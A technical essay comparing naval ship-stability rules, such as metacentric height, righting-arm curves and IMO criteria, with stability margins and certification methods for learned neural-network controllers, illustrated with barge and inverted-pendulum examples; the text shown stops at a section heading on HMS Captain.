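# Ship stability margins as a model for the safe operating envelope of learned controllers

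## Ship stability rules, learned controllers and the comparison between them

Ship stability is the ability of a floating vessel to return upright after wind, waves or a shift of weight has tilted it. Naval architects judge it by a few quantities that they can measure or calculate, and maritime rules set a minimum value for each. A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network, that engineers train rather than derive from equations. It turns measurements into control actions, such as a torque for a robot's joint or a rudder angle for a boat. Engineers have no equally settled way to state the conditions under which such a controller may safely run a machine. The purpose of comparing the two fields is to find out whether the naval method could supply one.

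### How a ship rights itself, and how it capsizes

Two forces act on a ship at rest. Its weight pulls down through the centre of gravity, whose position depends on where the steel, fuel and cargo lie. Buoyancy pushes up through the centre of buoyancy, the geometric centre of the underwater part of the hull. MIT's course text *Hydrodynamics for Ocean Engineers* (2003) explains that in equilibrium the two points lie on one vertical line. When the ship heels, or leans to one side, the centre of gravity does not move unless something on board shifts. But more of the hull goes under on the low side and some comes out on the high side, so the centre of buoyancy moves towards the low side.

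Weight and buoyancy then act along two parallel lines, and together they twist the ship. The horizontal distance between the lines is the righting arm, GZ. The twisting effect, as the Royal Navy's naval architect Brown defines it in *Capsize and Stability*, is

righting moment = weight × GZ.

A ship of 2,000 tonnes with a righting arm of 0.3 metres at some angle of heel has a moment of 600 tonne-metres turning it upright. At small angles, the metacentric height determines how fast the righting arm grows with heel. The Contact Patch's *Floating upright* credits the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre Bouguer with devising that measure. At larger angles the arm stops growing, shrinks and finally changes sign. Past that point, called the angle of vanishing stability, the ship's weight and buoyancy capsize it.

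The ship's potential energy gives the same result. *Fertile metastability* (2023), a physics paper mainly about liquid crystals, plots this energy against roll angle for a ship with a rectangular cross-section. The upright position is only metastable because it lies in a hollow of the energy curve, and a large enough push carries the ship over the rim to the stable, capsized position.

Naval architects assess a ship's stability in two conditions, intact and damaged. Intact stability is the ability of a ship with a whole hull to recover from the effects of wind, waves, a turn at speed or a heavy load hanging over the side. Damage stability concerns a ship with a hole in its hull. Flooding reduces buoyancy and usually the righting moment, and water that collects on only one side adds a heeling moment. Damage stability depends on the reserve of buoyancy (the watertight volume normally above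 the waterline) and how far the bulkheads confine the water. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, regulates the two conditions through separate instruments, listed in IMO's *Ship Design and Stability*. The distinction is less clear in accidents because, as Brown points out, a real capsize usually involves some flooding through a damaged door or hatch, or water trapped on deck.

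### Controllers, and how engineers train them

A feedback controller reads the condition of a machine and acts on it, over and over. The state is the set of numbers that describes the machine at one moment, the set point is the state that the controller should hold, and a disturbance is any outside influence that the controller does not choose. A convenient small example is the inverted pendulum with limited torque: a rod on a motorised pivot, with a motor too weak to lift the rod directly from hanging to upright. Its state is the rod's angle and angular velocity, its set point is upright and at rest, and a disturbance might be a knock. If the motor plays back a fixed sequence of torques, engineers speak of open-loop control. If the torque depends on the measured state, machine and controller act on each other and form a closed loop. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations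 of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, give a common notation for this. With state $s$, policy $\pi$ and disturbance $\eta$,

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi(s_t)) + \eta_t,$$

and a set point $s^*$ must satisfy $f(s^*, \pi(s^*)) = s^*$. Left undisturbed at the set point, the machine stays there.

"Stability" means almost the same thing for ships and controllers. *Stabilization Learning* (2026) defines it as the ability to return to an equilibrium after a perturbation, and Brown defines a ship's stability as its ability to return upright after something has heeled it. Control engineers also distinguish stability from safety. In an example from the *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025), an oven controller is stable if the temperature settles at the desired 200°F, and safe if the temperature never reaches 400°F. A stable controller can therefore be unsafe if the oven overheats and burns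 out a part before the temperature settles.

The comparison is weak where the restoring effect comes from. A ship's righting moment comes from the shape of its hull and the position of its weights, so it exists even with the power off. An upright pendulum, or a robot balanced by a learned controller, has no such moment, and the controller must produce all of it. Ship stability rules limit reliance on active devices for this reason. The annex to IMO's *Adoption of the International Code on Intact Stability, 2008* (2008) requires a ship with anti-rolling equipment to still meet the requirements if the equipment or its power supply fails.

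Engineers train policies in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a reward, which scores each step, and an algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error, mostly in simulation, to raise the expected total

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $\gamma$ is a factor below 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over starting states and chance events. In actor-critic methods, which are widely used, one network chooses actions and a second estimates the long-run reward that follows from each. The algorithm makes the first network more likely to choose actions with high estimates.

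In imitation learning, the policy copies an expert, which may be a person or a slower controller. *Policy Learning for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control with Application to USVs* (2022) trains a network to copy a controller for an unmanned surface vessel (a small boat without crew) that solves an optimisation problem at every step. Under the paper's error bound, with very many training samples, the probability that the copying error stays below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ is at least about $1 - R/\varepsilon$, where $R$ is the average error on the training data. If the average error is one hundredth of the tolerance, the copying error can still exceed the tolerance with a probability of up to about 1%. The theorem also assumes that inputs are drawn uniformly and independently from the training range, which is not true of a boat in a closed loop, because each state depends on the previous one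 and carries over its errors.

### Why a good average sets no limit on failure

Both ways of training optimise an average, and a policy can have an excellent average while failing badly in some situations. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) shows this on CartPole, a standard simulated task in which a moving cart balances a pole. König and colleagues picked six policies with a return of at least 490 out of a possible 500, all of them decision trees, which are easier to analyse than neural networks. The reward in this task covers the safety requirement completely, since the policy earns a point for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. They then computed step by step which states each policy could reach from any permitted start. They could not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps, and for one the proof ended after 27 steps.

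Part of that shortfall may come from the method, which overestimates the reachable states and sometimes ran out of memory. But the team found actual failures in two of the policies. One failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 random episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a state.

The failure rate of twelve in a hundred million applies only to the way the starting states were sampled, and a gust or a worn bearing would produce a different distribution of states. If the failing states lie close together, a disturbance that pushes the machine towards them will cause failures far more often than the sampled rate.

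In the pendulum test in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026), the best trained policy had an average return of −341, slightly better than the fallback controller's −373, though the difference is small compared with the variation in the results. The trained policy reached the goal in 77% of runs and the fallback in all of them, so choosing by average return would have selected the less reliable controller.

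Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, explains that training minimises the average loss over samples, and that where samples are rare or absent, the trained function's behaviour depends on the learning method's built-in tendencies, with little or no data to correct it. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, add that machines such as surgical robots and self-driving cars have so many possible outcomes that training samples cannot cover them even thinly.

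Learned controllers can still outperform hand-designed ones. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026), a study of a sea gate on the Danish coast, learned controllers kept a fjord's water level within its 25-centimetre safety range in three scenarios, while the baseline controller failed to do so in any of them. *Learning Robust Control Policies for Inverted Pose on Miniature Blimp Robots* (2026) reports a policy that turned a small blimp upside down and held it there. In tests with one of the robot's masses set at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 grams, the learned policy failed only at 5 grams, while a conventional controller succeeded only at 25, close to the mass for which its designers had tuned it. The learned policy has the wider range, but its lower limit is known only from these trials, which place it somewhere between 5 and 10 grams.

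Designers can sometimes prove properties of a learned controller. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) stress that learned policies carry no guarantees of their own. They then train a policy for a ten-state model of a quadrotor drone, together with a region in which they prove that neighbouring trajectories converge. Learned control lacks a common practice that sets which such quantity designers report, how large it must be and who checks it.

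### The four steps of the naval method

Shipping has that practice. For cargo and passenger ships of 24 metres and longer, the 2008 code works in four steps.

1. **A measurable quantity.** Naval architects calculate the righting arm at each angle of heel from the hull's shape and the height of the centre of gravity. They find that height by an inclining test: they move known weights across the finished ship and measure how much the heel changes.
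2. **A minimum value.** IMO sets floors for properties of the righting-arm curve, for example 0.055 metre-radians for the area under it up to 30°.
3. **A limit the operator can apply.** The designers condense the criteria into a curve of the smallest permissible metacentric height, or the highest permissible centre of gravity, at each draught. As Wärtsilä's *Curve of minimum operational metacentric height GM* explains, the ship's officers then need only calculate the present metacentric height, correct it for liquid moving in the tanks and compare it with the curve.
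4. **An approval.** The government whose flag the ship flies approves a stability booklet, which must contain enough information for the master to keep the ship within the rules. Software that supplements the booklet needs approval too.

These steps could transfer to learned controllers even though hydrostatics cannot. The third step is easy to overlook. A captain can use a limiting curve instead of analysing the dynamics of capsizing before leaving port. Without one, the captain must either keep to a loading condition that someone has already studied or do the calculation for the new one. An operator of a learned controller would need a similarly simple guide, perhaps a chart of permitted payload against wind speed.

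Naval architects set stability criteria without a complete theory of capsizing. IMO acknowledges in the code's preamble that problems of stability safety "have generally not yet been solved", and that ships in waves should be treated as dynamical systems. Brown writes that nobody can fully solve the coupled equations of a ship's motion for real cases, so naval architects rely on empirical criteria based on the still-water curve. This is somewhat encouraging for learned controllers, because a minimum value can be useful before the system is fully understood, provided there is evidence that the chosen quantity distinguishes systems that survive from those that fail.

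### Safety reserves, from bridges to machine learning

The naval minimum values are a form of safety reserve, an older engineering device that keeps a gap between the conditions a structure meets and those that would break it. Builders have added spare strength since antiquity, but they began to specify it in numbers much later. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) traces the term "safety factor" to an 1858 manual by W. J. M. Rankine, and notes that in the 1860s the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension. A safety factor is the ratio of the breaking load to the actual load, while a safety margin is the difference between them. A cable that breaks at 10 tonnes and carries 4 has a safety factor of 2.5 and a safety margin of 6 tonnes.

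Engineers use these reserves against five sources of failure: unexpectedly high loads, unexpectedly poor material, an imperfect theory of how failure occurs, unknown failure mechanisms, and human error. Statistics can help with loads and materials. Hansson bases his argument on the other three, because a calculation cannot easily correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong. In his example, a good engineer would fit lifeboats to a nearly unsinkable ship even if a risk analysis proved them a waste of money. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) later sorted 24 safety principles into four categories: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards.

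Varshney carried these four categories into machine learning in 2016. For safety reserves he let $\theta$ stand for what the designer does not know, such as how far the data met in use differ from the training data. $R(h,\theta)$ is the expected loss of a model $h$ under $\theta$, and $R^*(\theta)$ is the loss of the best model for that $\theta$. The designer then limits the worst case of either

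$$\frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)} \quad \text{or} \quad R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta),$$

by analogy with the safety factor and the safety margin. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) follows Varshney's scheme but takes the margin to be the difference between a model's performance in training and in the open world.

A cable's 6-tonne margin measures how much more load it can take before breaking. Neither definition measures the distance to failure in this way. Varshney's ratio compares a model with the best available model, so a model can score a perfect 1 and still fail where the best model fails. The 2019 definition compares a model with its own past performance. For a moving machine, a closer equivalent to the naval margin is how far its state or operating conditions can change before the controller loses control, such as how far the rod can tilt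 or how heavy the load can grow. Control theory offers such measures, but the machine-learning literature on safety reserves mostly does not.

Recent proposals for large AI models use this vocabulary even more loosely. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) recommends factors of safety, among other engineering practices, for systems built on language models. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) sets out "safety buffers", one of which multiplies a model's training compute by scores for its autonomy and its reach. Both scores are relative to the most advanced or most widely used system at the time, so a competitor's new release can change a model's number, whereas a ship's righting arm does not depend on other ships.

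Assurance specialists object to the transfer as a whole. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) contrasts hardware, which fails partly at random and at rates engineers can measure, with software, which fails systematically, in the same way whenever the same conditions recur. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that developers keep retraining and extending AI systems after release, whereas aircraft software stays frozen once certified. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) also finds that conventional safety standards do not apply directly to learning algorithms, but it recommends limiting the conditions in which a learned component may operate, which is the same as the third naval step.

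No published work found so far compares ship stability rules directly with learned control, though neural networks have been applied to ships. *A GRNN Neural Network-Based Surrogate Model for Ship Dynamic Stability Calculation* uses one to speed up a stability calculation, and Bertilsson and Persson, in a thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, use one in a controller for the fins that damp a ship's rolling. The comparison therefore draws on two separate literatures, and each match between a naval quantity and a control quantity needs its own test. Lyapunov functions already appear in both literatures. Brown mentions attempts to apply them to ships, and Vernade and colleagues present them as a standard tool for proving that a closed loop is stable. A Lyapunov function assigns every state an energy-like number that never rises as the system moves, which lets an engineer establish stability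 without solving the equations of motion.

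## Metacentric height and the stability of a controller near its set point

Metacentric height governs a ship's resistance to a very small heel. It is the naval quantity with the closest counterpart in control theory, because control engineers analyse a closed loop near its set point in nearly the same way as naval architects analyse a small heel. They imagine a small disturbance and calculate whether the resulting forces shrink or enlarge it.

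### Where metacentric height comes from

Naval architects measure heights from the keel, K. Let B be the centre of buoyancy, G the centre of gravity and $V$ the underwater volume, and suppose the ship heels by a small angle $\varphi$, in radians. At a distance $y$ from the centreline, the water climbs the hull by $y\varphi$ on the low side and drops by the same amount on the high side, so a thin wedge of underwater volume moves across the ship. Multiplying each piece of that volume by its distance from the centreline, and adding up, gives $\varphi I$, where

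$$I = \int y^2\, dA$$

is the second moment of area of the waterplane, the slice through the hull at the water's surface. The centre of buoyancy therefore moves sideways by $\varphi I/V$.

A vertical line through its new position crosses the ship's centreline at the metacentre, M. The line leans at the angle $\varphi$ to the centreline and starts $\varphi I/V$ to one side, so it reaches the centreline at a height $I/V$ above B. The metacentric height is then

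$$GM = KB + BM - KG, \qquad BM = \frac{I}{V},$$

and at small angles a ship of weight $W$ has a righting arm of $GM\sin\varphi$ and a righting moment of about $W \cdot GM \cdot \varphi$.

Take a box-shaped barge 40 metres long with a beam of 10 metres, floating in fresh water at a draught of 2.5 metres. It displaces 1,000 cubic metres and so weighs 1,000 tonnes. Its centre of buoyancy is at half the draught, so KB is 1.25 m. For a rectangular waterplane, $BM$ is the beam squared divided by twelve times the draught, which is 100/30 or 3.33 m. If the centre of gravity is 4.0 m above the keel,

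$$GM = 1.25 + 3.33 - 4.00 = 0.58 \text{ m}.$$

At 5° of heel, the righting arm is about 5 centimetres and the righting moment about 51 tonne-metres. GM depends strongly on beam. At the same draught and KG, a barge 11 metres wide would have a GM of 1.28 m, more than double.

If the crew then shift cargo from the hold to the deck and raise KG to 4.6 m, GM becomes −0.02 m and the barge no longer stays upright. It may not capsize, however, because the waterplane of a vertical-sided hull widens as it heels. The barge comes to rest where $\tan\varphi = \sqrt{-2\,GM/BM}$, here about 6° to one side. Seafarers call this an angle of loll. The sign of GM determines whether the upright position is stable, but if it is unstable, what happens next depends on the hull's shape at larger angles.

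### Liquid in part-filled tanks

The calculation so far treats everything on board as fixed. Liquid in a part-filled tank runs to the low side when the ship heels and carries weight with it. The geometry is the same as for the wedge of buoyancy, with the opposite effect. If the tank's surface has a second moment of area $i$, the loss of metacentric height is

$$\frac{\rho_{\text{liquid}}}{\rho_{\text{water}}} \cdot \frac{i}{V}.$$

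The formula does not include the liquid's depth, so a shallow layer reduces the metacentric height as much as a half-full tank does, provided the layer covers the tank floor and can move freely.

Suppose the barge has one fresh-water tank, 7 metres long and as wide as the hull, with the total weight and KG unchanged. Then $i$ is 7 × 10³/12, or 583 m⁴, and dividing by 1,000 m³ gives a loss of 0.58 m, the barge's entire metacentric height. A lengthwise bulkhead down the middle of the tank cuts the loss to a quarter, 0.15 m, because $i$ grows with the cube of the width.

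IMO requires designers to count this free-surface effect in every loading condition. Its 2008 code also requires a safe margin at every stage of the voyage, allowing for ice, water absorbed by the cargo and fuel burned by the engines. Reed (1885), in *A Treatise on the Stability of Ships*, had already described merchant steamers with very small initial stability, which varied greatly during a voyage as they used up fuel and their cargo shifted.

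### The same calculation for a closed loop

Write the machine's motion as $\dot{x} = f(x,u)$, where $x$ is the state and $u = \pi(x)$ is the policy's action. Near the set point $x^*$, a small deviation $\delta$ obeys approximately

$$\dot{\delta} = J\delta, \qquad J = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x},$$

with every slope taken at the set point. Engineers call this step linearisation. The deviation dies away if every eigenvalue of the matrix $J$ has a negative real part, and grows if any has a positive one. For a neural network, software can calculate the slope $\partial\pi/\partial x$ by the automatic differentiation that training already uses.

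Two complications have no equivalent in the barge calculation. Many networks consist of flat pieces joined at kinks, and if a kink falls exactly on the set point, the slope has no single value there. A network may also output a small torque at the set point, which holds the machine slightly off it, much as an off-centre weight gives a ship a permanent list. *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) avoids this offset with a network whose output at the set point is exactly zero.

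Take the inverted pendulum again, now with numbers. It has a mass of 1 kg at the end of a light rod 1 metre long, $g$ is 10 m/s², and light friction resists the motion with 0.5 N·m for each rad/s. With $\theta$ as the angle from upright,

$$\ddot{\theta} = 10\sin\theta - 0.5\,\dot{\theta} + u.$$

Suppose two trained policies behave approximately like clipped linear laws, where each applies a restoring torque proportional to the tilt, up to a limit. Policy A has a gain of 15 N·m/rad and a limit of 7 N·m, and Policy B has a gain of 30 N·m/rad and a limit of 4 N·m. Neither reacts to angular velocity, so friction supplies all the damping.

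Near upright, gravity exerts a toppling torque on the rod of 10 N·m per radian of tilt. The net restoring slope is 15 − 10 = 5 N·m/rad for A and 30 − 10 = 20 N·m/rad for B, so B looks four times better. The barge's stability is also a difference between two terms. Its waterplane contributes a BM of 3.33 m, its centre of gravity lies 2.75 m above its centre of buoyancy, and GM is the first minus the second. The controller corresponds to the waterplane, and a heavier load on the rod to a higher KG. A mass of 1.5 kg would reduce A's net slope to zero, while B could hold nearly 3 kg. However, B's gain applies only up to a tilt of about 8°, where its motor reaches its limit.

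### Gain, phase and delay margins

The eigenvalues show only whether the nominal loop is stable. Control engineers use three standard margins, all local, to measure how much the loop can change before it becomes unstable.

The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the loop can change before the loop becomes unstable. (Control engineers often shorten it to GM, which is also the symbol for metacentric height, but the two are unrelated.) For a machine that is unstable by itself, the margin has a lower limit as well as an upper one, so *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) defines it as an interval around the nominal gain. Policy A needs at least two thirds of the torque it commands and policy B needs at least one third, so A becomes unstable first as the motor weakens.

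The phase margin is the extra lag, expressed as an angle, that the loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. It applies at the frequency where a signal returns from one trip around the loop at its original size. Dividing the phase margin by that frequency gives the delay margin, the longest extra delay the loop can tolerate.

If the pendulum's policy acts on an angle that is $\tau$ seconds old, that angle is roughly $\theta - \tau\dot{\theta}$, and the torque becomes $-K\theta + K\tau\dot{\theta}$, where $K$ is the gain. The second term pushes in the direction of motion and counteracts friction. The pendulum becomes unstable when $K\tau$ exceeds 0.5, which corresponds to a delay of 33 milliseconds for A and 17 milliseconds for B.

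| Near upright | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Net restoring slope | 5 N·m/rad | 20 N·m/rad |
| Least share of commanded torque that keeps it stable | 67% | 33% |
| Mass at which upright becomes unstable | 1.5 kg | 3 kg |
| Time for a small wobble to halve | 2.8 s | 2.8 s |
| Phase margin | 4.3° | 4.3° |
| Delay margin | 33 ms | 17 ms |

B leads on three measures, ties on two and loses on the last. The tie in phase margin is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, but it shows that controllers with equal phase margins can differ twofold in how much delay they tolerate. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) warns that loops with acceptable gain and phase margins can have poor delay margins. It recommends testing the delay margin directly by adding delay to the loop's input, which works for any controller. It also suggests a minimum delay margin of around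 10% of the rise time, the time the system takes to respond to a new command. This is roughly 50 ms for A and 25 ms for B, so both policies would fail.

The classical margins also consider only one change at a time, so a loop with large gain and phase margins can still become unstable under a tiny change in both together. The disk margin accounts for simultaneous changes. Machines with several inputs and outputs are harder to assess, and *Generalized Nyquist Criterion Limitations and Misconceptions for Frequency Domain Stability Analysis* (2026) argues that gain and phase margins do not carry over to them. A drone or a robot arm has no single number equivalent to the GM of a ship, whose roll is described by one angle.

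### How engineers calculate margins for neural networks

A linear margin assumes a linear controller. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (Wafi, 2026) points out that an engineer cannot simply substitute a neural network into the formula, and may use the margin only for a justified linearisation around an equilibrium.

The older way to cover the whole network is the method of quadratic constraints, which *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) applied to feedback loops. A typical neuron turns an input $v$ into an output $w$ between zero and $v$, so $w(v-w) \ge 0$. The method replaces each neuron with this inequality. A solver then searches for an energy-like Lyapunov function that decreases over time for every controller consistent with the inequalities. If it finds one, the real network is stable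 too, but the network may still be stable if the search fails, because the inequalities also admit many functions that the network does not compute. *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) adds the network's inequalities as one more term in a test that already covers delays and uncertain parameters.

Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, used the method to train a policy to a required disk margin. After each reinforcement-learning step, they checked whether the new network met the margin and, if they could not certify that it did, replaced it with a nearby network that met it. In simulation, the policy balanced a flexible rod on a cart with a guaranteed gain margin of 3 decibels (a factor of about 1.4) and a phase margin of 20°. Its reward was about 2,250 out of a possible 4,000, compared with about 1,500 for a linear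 controller with the same guarantee and about 3,000 for networks with no guarantee. A designer could therefore require a minimum margin, as a maritime rule requires a minimum GM, and still gain something from learning. However, the guarantee covered a model with a rigid rod, and only the margin allowed for the rod's bending.

Later work made the analysis much less pessimistic. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, studied a small pendulum whose motor was just strong enough to hold it at any angle, and let the delivered torque err by up to 25% at every instant. They measured the area of the set of starting angles and speeds from which they could prove stability. Quadratic constraints alone certified an area of 0.80 rad·rad/s. For the same controller, a verification program certified 6.0 by calculating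 guaranteed bounds on the actual equations over ever smaller boxes of inputs. Training the controller and its certificate together raised this to 8.1. Most of the improvement came from better analysis of an unchanged policy, so a regulator who relied on the first figure would have badly underrated the controller. The better analysis took nearly two hours of computing time, compared with about two seconds for quadratic constraints alone.

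Some such proofs still use linearisation. Hu and colleagues found that their solver is too conservative very close to the set point, so they certify a small ball around it by linearisation and use the solver for the rest of the region. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) derives stability certificates from quadratic constraints and proves that, for one unstable machine with a torque limit, an implicit network achieves a lower cost than any admissible linear controller.

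Ordinary training can produce much thinner margins than these methods can guarantee. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, trained four kinds of policy on the same cost function they used for a linear controller. On a standard benchmark of two masses joined by a spring, the linear controller had a gain margin of 21.15 decibels, so its gain could rise about elevenfold. The learned policies had margins of 1.43 to 2.85 decibels, which allow a rise of only 18 to 39%. The learned policies tolerated more delay, 0.25 to 0.52 seconds compared with 0.17 for the linear controller, probably because they used less than half the control effort and responded more slowly. In a chemical-reactor test, however, the linear controller had the larger margin for both gain and delay. The formulas behind these figures apply to linear loops, so for a network they describe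 at most its behaviour near the set point.

Engineers can also measure a loop's response by driving the real machine with oscillating commands. *End-to-End Low-Level Neural Control of an Industrial-Grade 6D Magnetic Levitation System* (2025) did this with a network trained to imitate a manufacturer's controller. Although its training had included no such oscillations, the network closely reproduced the controller's response, with slightly less robustness. Of these methods, this is the closest to a naval trial because it tests the finished machine and does not depend on a model.

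### When a margin is too large

A higher GM makes a ship harder to heel, but it also makes it roll faster. The natural roll period is

$$T = \frac{2\pi k}{\sqrt{g \cdot GM}},$$

where $k$, the radius of gyration, describes how far the ship's mass lies from the roll axis. Taking $k$ as 4 metres, the barge with a GM of 0.58 m rolls once in about 10.5 seconds. Heavy ballast that lowered KG to 1.5 m would raise GM to 3.08 m and shorten the period to 4.6 seconds. Suppose it rolls 15° to each side. The peak sideways acceleration that the rolling causes 10 metres above the axis increases from about 0.9 to 5 m/s², half the strength of gravity. Cargo breaks loose and people fall, which is why newer IMO guidelines include a criterion for excessive acceleration.

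The pendulum also swings faster as its net slope grows, with a period of 2.8 seconds under A and 1.4 under B. A large GM never makes a ship's upright position unstable, because buoyancy responds to heel without any computation. But a policy's torque always arrives late, and above a certain gain this delay makes the set point unstable.

Delays of the relevant size are common. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) lists their sources as sensing, state estimation, the policy's own computation, communication and the motor's response. A policy that runs at 10 to 50 hertz updates its command every 20 to 100 milliseconds. Many simulators also pause the physics while the policy computes, so a policy can be trained without any delays.

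At 20 hertz, each command is held for 50 milliseconds, which acts like an average delay of 25 milliseconds. Policy A remains stable with 8 milliseconds to spare, but Policy B becomes unstable. By a rough energy balance, Policy B's pendulum rocks about 15° to either side without falling, because once the motor reaches its limit, the delayed torque adds less energy than friction removes. Like the barge with negative GM, it settles into a bad condition that the local analysis could not predict. At 10 hertz, both policies lose stability.

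Experiments on robots show the same sensitivity. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies moved smoothly with a total delay of about 40 milliseconds, of which the network's computation took 5. When the computation took 60 milliseconds, the policies jittered markedly and performed much worse. In *Homeward* (2026), robot policies acting on observations a quarter of a second old scored 15 to 48 points lower on tests. Neither experiment identifies the delay at which the controller becomes unstable, and performance can suffer well before that point.

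*Stability Analysis and Data-Driven State Estimation for Generalized Persidskii Systems* (2026) located the stability boundary of a controller for an electric motor drive. The predicted limit was a delay of 18.2 milliseconds, and the controller stayed stable up to about 18. A black-box version without the same mathematical structure failed at about 14. The agreement between prediction and test is encouraging, but the test used a simple approximation of delay, and Wafi cautions that such approximations can shift the stability boundary.

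A designer can also compensate for delay. Wafi trains a policy without delay and then adds a Smith predictor, a model that estimates what the machine would be doing without the delay. If the model is exact, the delay drops out of the stability calculation, though the machine still responds late. If the model is inexact, the error in the assumed delay must stay below a bound that depends on the loop's frequency response. The proof requires a machine that is stable without control, so it would not cover the pendulum. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) finds that most learning methods designed for delay offer no formal proof of stability.

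High gain amplifies sensor noise as well. Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025), in *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, trained a network to keep the mirrors aligned at LIGO, an observatory that detects gravitational waves with lasers. Pressure from the laser light makes the alignment unstable. Stronger control rejects ground vibration better but shakes the mirrors with sensor noise, while weaker control risks losing stability. The network cut control noise between 10 and 30 hertz more than thirtyfold and held the mirrors for well over an hour in total. Requirements for a controller should therefore set a maximum gain as well as a minimum, and the maximum depends on the delay and noise of the particular machine.

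### Moving liquid and a controller's internal state

Some policies keep numbers in memory from one step to the next, and measuring only the machine's position and speed does not reveal them. Even the standard industrial controller, PID, works this way. It responds to the error, its running total and its rate of change. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc, 2026) shows that the digital form of PID is exactly a small recurrent network whose memory holds the running total and the last error.

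Such memory can use up a margin much as moving liquid does. Give policy A an extra torque proportional to the running total of the tilt, with gain $K_i$. Near upright, the loop is now stable only if

$$0.5 \times 5 > K_i > 0,$$

so any $K_i$ above 2.5 N·m per rad·s makes it unstable. The immediate response to a tilt is still 15 N·m/rad. An engineer who looked only at that slope would calculate the same healthy 5 N·m/rad as before, just as an officer who treated the water in the barge's tank as solid cargo would calculate a GM of 0.58 m. The remedy is to include the memory in the state before linearising. The 2024 method of Junnarkar and colleagues does so, for a network with two internal states.

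The match is loose in other respects. The static effect of free liquid always reduces stability, and a naval architect calculates it from the tank's dimensions and subtracts it from the metacentric height. A controller's memory can also improve stability, for instance when the controller compares successive angles to estimate speed and uses the estimate to add damping. There is no separate formula for the memory's effect, because it depends on the machine and the rest of the policy.

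In a slow roll, the liquid's position depends only on the current heel, but a policy's memory depends on everything that happened earlier. The policy can therefore apply different torques to two pendulums at the same angle and speed. A bulkhead in the tank restores most of the lost GM, but the cap that engineers often put on a controller's running total does not change the margin near the set point, because it has no effect while the total is small. The cap does limit the damage after a long disturbance.

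## The righting-arm curve and the region a controller can recover from

Metacentric height predicts how a ship resists a small heel, but not how far it can heel and still return upright. To find that limit, naval architects plot the righting arm GZ against the angle of heel, from upright to the point of capsize. The nearest counterpart for a controller is the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the closed loop returns to its set point.

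### The shape of the curve

The curve starts at zero, because an upright ship has no righting arm, and its slope there is the metacentric height. If the arm kept growing at that rate, it would equal GM at one radian, or 57.3°. On a hull with vertical sides it grows faster at first, because the waterplane widens as the hull leans:

$$GZ = \sin\varphi\left(GM + \tfrac{1}{2}\,BM\tan^2\varphi\right).$$

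This formula fails once the deck edge goes under water or the bottom corner on the high side rises out of it. After that, the waterplane narrows and the centre of buoyancy moves sideways more slowly, so the righting arm peaks and then falls to zero at the angle of vanishing stability.

Freeboard, the height of the deck edge above the water, therefore has a large effect on the curve but none on its initial slope. The calculation of GM for the barge in the previous section did not use the deck height. Here are two versions of that barge with the same weight and centre of gravity, one with its deck 4 metres above the keel and the other with its deck at 5 metres.

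| | Deck at 4 m | Deck at 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Metacentric height | 0.58 m | 0.58 m |
| Freeboard | 1.5 m | 2.5 m |
| Deck edge goes under at | 17° | 27° |
| Largest righting arm | 0.25 m, at 21° | 0.52 m, at 32° |
| Angle of vanishing stability | 36° | 53° |
| Righting energy | 89 tonne-metres | 244 tonne-metres |

The righting energy is the area under the curve times the barge's weight of 1,000 tonnes. It is the work that wind or waves must do to heel the barge slowly until it capsizes. Making the barge's sides one metre higher nearly triples this energy.

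Both curves assume a watertight hull. On a real ship, hatches, doors and ventilators go under at some angle and let water in, and the curves don't apply beyond that angle. Reed's *A Treatise on the Stability of Ships* gives the example of the ironclad *Iron Duke*, whose stability vanished at 84° as long as the armoured battery on its deck stayed watertight. With the battery's doors open, water would pour in at about 50° of heel, and the angle of vanishing stability would fall to about 76°.

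### The loss of HMS *Captain*

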